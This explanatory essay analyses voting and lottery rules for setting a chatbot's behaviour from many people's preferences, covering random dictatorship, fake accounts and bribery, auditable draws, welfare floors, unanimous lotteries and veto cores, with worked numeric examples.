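Random dictatorship gives every minority a chance of deciding the outcome in proportion to its size, including a minority that wants to do harm. Suppose two of 100 participants want a chatbot to help people make poisons. Under majority rule, they would need 49 more votes, so they would almost never get their way. Under random dictatorship, their first choice wins with probability 0.02. Strategyproofness doesn't prevent this, because it only removes the incentive to lie about preferences, and these participants are voting honestly.

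If the developer makes $k$ independent draws, the chance that at least one of them picks a malicious participant is $1-0.98^k$.

| Independent draws | Chance of at least one malicious outcome |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 35 | 51% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 228 | 99% |

A model that made a fresh draw for each of a million such requests would help with about 20,000 of them. Fresh draws make the results nearly proportional, but a single draw is safer if one bad answer can do irreversible damage, because it leaves a 98% chance that no such answer ever appears.

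Some randomised rules give the two no chance of getting their favourite. A maximal lottery, for example, never picks an option that loses every pairwise majority vote. But the Nash Lottery and MaxParC protect this minority like any other, so the two keep a 2% chance of getting their favourite even if they refuse every compromise. Extremists can also profit from just the threat of a draw, as Cederborg's example of the fanatic showed.

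### Fake accounts and bought votes

The two attackers can also open more accounts. With eight extra accounts, they hold 10 of 108 ballots, and their chance of winning rises from 2% to 9.3%. Each ballot is equally likely to be drawn, so attackers with $a$ accounts among $h$ honest participants win with probability $a/(h+a)$. While their share of the ballots is small, doubling their accounts almost doubles their chance.

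Under majority rule, by contrast, if 1,000 people split 600 to 400, the losing side gains nothing from its first 199 fake accounts but wins with 201. Under random dictatorship, 201 fake accounts would raise its chance of winning from 40% to 50%. Random dictatorship therefore rewards small frauds that would not change the result under majority rule, but even a large fraud cannot guarantee a win.

A rule is *false-name-proof* if no participant can gain by submitting several reports under different names. Random dictatorship is strategyproof but not false-name-proof. In 2008, Vincent Conitzer described the rules that treat options alike and never reward people for adding accounts or not voting. Such a rule either chooses an option at random regardless of the ballots, or draws two options at random, picks one if every ballot prefers it to the other, and otherwise flips a coin between them. An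 extra account doesn't help because it can only turn a unanimous preference into a coin flip.

Unfortunately, this rule helps extremists. If the poison policy is one of three options, two of the three possible pairs include it. A single malicious ballot forces a coin flip for either pair, so the policy wins a third of the time. It is more practical to check people's identities or, as Frazier proposes, to invite a random sample of citizens so that nobody can sign themselves up.

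Identity checks don't stop a briber from buying real people's votes. Suppose 1,000 people have the same favourite policy, and each would pay $1,000 to avoid the policy the briber wants. Under random dictatorship, someone who sells her vote raises the briber's chance of winning by a thousandth, which costs her $1. The briber can therefore buy a 10% chance for a little over $100, even though the group's expected loss is $100,000. Votes may be just as cheap under majority rule, where one ballot rarely matters, but the briber would have to buy more than 500 to change the result.

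Secret ballots help prevent bribery because a briber can't check how the people he paid voted. The organisers should also collect every ballot before the draw. If they named the dictator first and then asked her to choose, a briber would only have to pay one person.

Agreements without money are harder to prevent, and some are welcome. In the earlier example with three draft policies, A's and C's supporters could both gain by agreeing to name B. Such an agreement can't reduce an outsider's chance of being drawn, but it leaves her worse off if someone who joined it is drawn and names a policy she likes less than the one they would otherwise have named.

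### A draw that outsiders can check

Nobody can tell from the winning ballot whether the draw was honest. If 25% of the ballots name the organiser's preferred option, and she can secretly repeat the draw, she has a 76% chance of getting that option within five attempts. Participants therefore need a procedure that they can check:

1. The organisers close the vote and publish a numbered list of anonymous ballots.
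2. They name a public source of randomness that nobody can yet know, such as a state lottery result on a later date, and a formula for turning it into a ballot number. (In practice, they should announce this before the vote.)
3. They apply the formula once and accept the result.

Suppose there are 100 ballots, numbered 0 to 99, and the winning ballot's number is the remainder when a three-digit lottery number is divided by the number of ballots. If the lottery number is 734, ballot 34 wins. The organisers have to finalise the list of ballots before the lottery draw, because one extra ballot would change the remainder to 27 and two would change it to 20. An organiser who already knew the lottery number could keep adding ballots until one she liked won.

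Publishing the ballots makes secrecy harder to protect, because a voter could prove how she voted by ranking her lower choices in an unusual order. The organisers could instead publish a cryptographic hash of the ballots, a short code that would change if anyone altered one, and let a trusted auditor see the ballots themselves.

The ban on second draws matters for honesty as well as trust. Suppose a voter values X at 1 and Y at 0.7, and thinks there is an even chance that the organisers would refuse to accept X and draw again. If a new draw is worth 0.3 to her, naming X is worth 0.65 on average when her ballot is drawn, so she does better by naming Y. The organisers can avoid this by publishing a list of banned options before the vote, collecting full rankings, and carrying out the drawn voter's highest-ranked permitted option. Voters then do best by ranking the options honestly, as long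 as the list doesn't depend on the ballots.

A chatbot is harder to audit than a public meeting. If it makes a new draw for each answer, a user can get another draw by asking again. If the developer uses the single model that Wojtowicz and colleagues describe, there is no separate draw to inspect. An auditor could ask the same question 1,000 times and check whether an answer that should appear 30% of the time appears about 300 times. But she would also have to check the training to know whether 30% was the right figure.

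### Floors under each person's welfare

Somebody still has to decide what the draw may select. One approach is to use the welfare floors that Wojtowicz and colleagues propose. They call this harm-bounded alignment, and with equal weights for everyone it means solving

$$\max_{\psi}\ \sum_n\theta_n\cdot\psi\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta_n\cdot\psi\ge b_n\ \text{ for every participant } n.$$

Here $\theta_n$ and $\psi$ are again a participant's weights and the model's impact vector, and $b_n$ is that participant's floor. They prove that the solution is the same as maximising total welfare with extra weight on people who would otherwise fall below their floors. The floor could also be the welfare a person gets from random dictatorship instead of coin flips, or it could limit her loss to some fraction of the most she could gain.

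The choice of floor matters when one participant is malicious. Suppose the only query asks for help with a poison, 99 people want the model to refuse, and one wants it to help. If nobody may do worse than under coin flips, the model has to flip a coin, because refusing more than half the time would leave the malicious person worse off. He gets his way half the time, compared with 1% under random dictatorship. With more queries, the developer could make up for this by favouring him on others, but only on ones he cares about.

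Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe a constraint in the opposite direction, which limits how much accommodating one person may reduce everyone else's average welfare. It is better suited to handling an extremist, but the developer would have to rely on the other participants' reports to calculate the harm to them.

Even without extremists, floors can reward people for exaggerating harm. For example, a group might have nine people like Maya, whose weights on medical detail and political jokes were $(4,-1)$, and one like Tom, whose weights were $(-1,4)$. As before, half the queries are medical and half ask for a joke. The floor is that nobody may do worse than under coin flips.

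| Method | Full medical answer | Joke | Tom's welfare | Welfare of each of the nine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total, no floors | 100% | 0% | −1.25 | 1.25 | 10 |
| Random dictatorship | 90% | 10% | −1 | 1 | 8 |
| Floors, Tom is honest | 100% | 62.5% | 0 | 0.94 | 8.44 |
| Floors, Tom claims $(-4,4)$ | 100% | 100% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 7.5 |

If Tom is honest, his loss from the full medical answers is 0.25, and the model has to tell jokes 62.5% of the time to offset it. The result is the same as if the developer had counted him as 2.25 people. If he claims to dislike full answers four times as much as he does, his reported loss is 1, and the model has to joke every time to offset it. He gains 0.75, and total welfare drops below what random dictatorship would produce. Rescaling everyone's weights to the same length wouldn't help, because whether Tom meets a floor of zero depends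 only on the ratio of his two weights.

### Lotteries that every stakeholder accepts

A stricter limit is to require everyone's consent to the lottery itself. In *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026) consider stakeholders such as a safety team, a compliance group or an affected community, each of which can block an AI system's release. A developer who can't satisfy them all with one model might do so with a mixture, for example by sending 90% of traffic to a powerful but riskier model and 10% to a more robust one.

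Each stakeholder scores every option and accepts a lottery if its expected score reaches some minimum. The developer doesn't know the scores or the minimums, and can only propose lotteries and hear "yes" or "no". One example from Choo and colleagues has three stakeholders and three options.

| Stakeholder | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
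| Second | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

No single option is acceptable to all three stakeholders, but they all accept a lottery that gives the options chances of 25%, 60% and 15%. To find such a lottery, the basic algorithm first proposes option 1 for certain, which the second stakeholder rejects. It then queries her on mixtures of options she accepts and options she rejects, narrowing down the point where her answer changes, until it has determined exactly which lotteries she accepts. It next proposes the one with the highest chance of option 1. The third stakeholder rejects that, so the algorithm finds his limits too and proposes 29.7%, 57.8% and 12.5%. All three accept this lottery, so the algorithm never has to find the first stakeholder's limits.

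Sometimes no such lottery exists. If there are two options and two stakeholders each insist on at least a 60% chance of a different one, the algorithm proves that they can't agree. Choo and colleagues consider this proof useful because the developer can then add safer options instead of continuing to search.

The paper's analysis deliberately excludes strategic reporting, but the example shows why it matters. The final lottery gives the second stakeholder an expected score of exactly 0.7. If she states a minimum of 0.8, the algorithm ends at a lottery of about 17%, 70% and 12.5%, which gives her 0.8. If she states a minimum of 0.9, the algorithm reports that no acceptable lottery exists. She therefore has a reason to overstate her minimum, but not by too much.

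A malicious stakeholder can reject everything, so unanimity suits a few accountable bodies better than an open public vote. Unanimity also protects people only before the draw. The lottery everyone accepts still has a 30% chance of producing option 1, which the second and third stakeholders would reject on its own.

### Collective consent

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that give smaller groups a veto. Each participant ranks the options and says which ones are acceptable. The rule then returns a list of permitted options, which may be empty or contain all of them, and a later procedure, which could be a lottery, chooses from the list.

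Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded this work through a project called Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems, and it also supported Choo and colleagues. The project aims to combine people's views on acceptable risk into safety specifications, which a "gatekeeper" AI could use to limit risks from other AI agents.

Their Disapproval Veto Core lets a group $S$ of the $n$ participants block an option if

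- no member of $S$ finds the option acceptable, and
- all the members agree in preferring more than a share $1-|S|/n$ of the options to it.

Small groups can therefore block only what they all rank near the bottom. Suppose ten people vote on five draft policies, and draft E would let a chatbot coach users through extreme diets. Three voters who are recovering from eating disorders rank E last. Because they are 30% of the voters, they can block E only if they all prefer more than 70% of the drafts to it. They all prefer the other four drafts, which are 80% of the total, so they can block E even if the other seven voters like it best.

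If one of the three found E acceptable, the other two would have to prefer more than 80% of the drafts to it, and they would fail. The three would also fail if one of them ranked D below E, because they would then agree on only three better drafts, or 60%.

This rule also deals well with the two people who want help making poisons. If the other 98 rank that policy last, they can block it before the draw. The two can't block anything unless there are more than 50 options.

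The rule can permit an option most people reject if the objectors don't agree on enough better ones. Dong and colleagues tested it on 319 cases in which annotators had ranked four AI answers to an ethical question and could mark answers as unacceptable. In 52 cases, the rule permitted an answer that fewer than half of the annotators accepted. Requiring approval from at least half avoided this, but in 50 cases that requirement permitted an answer that a group of objectors could have vetoed.

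They therefore recommend a variant, the Approval-Weighted Veto Core, which compares the number of objectors with the number of people who accept the option, rather than with all participants. It permits only options that at least half of the participants accept, and it had neither problem in the tests. It also makes vetoes easier. In the diet example, two objectors would be enough to veto an option with eight supporters.

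Dong and colleagues assume that people report honestly and leave incentives to future work. Suppose ten people report the following preferences over five more drafts, and random dictatorship then chooses from the permitted list.

| People | Ranking | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | A, B, C, D, E | None |
| 3 | B, C, D, A, E | None |
| 2 | C, B, D, E, A | A |

The two objectors would have to prefer more than 80% of the drafts to A to block it. They prefer exactly 80%, so A stays on the list. The draw gives A a 50% chance, B 30% and C 20%. Now suppose one of B's three supporters falsely ranks A last and calls it unacceptable. She and the two real objectors can then block A. B becomes the best permitted draft for the five people who wanted A, so its chance rises to 80%. If she values B at 1, C at 0.6 and A at 0.3, her expected utility rises from 0.57 to 0.92.

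Her lie would have had no effect under plain random dictatorship, which uses only voters' first choices. It works here because the list of permitted options depends on the same reports as the draw. The three works on these limits don't solve this problem, and Wojtowicz and colleagues don't claim that their welfare floors are strategyproof.

A developer could ask one group to set the limits and another to take part in the draw. People in the second group would have no reason to lie, but those in the first might still block a tolerable option to improve the chances of one they prefer. Or the developer could set the limits before asking anybody, which keeps the draw strategyproof but lets the developer decide what counts as harm.
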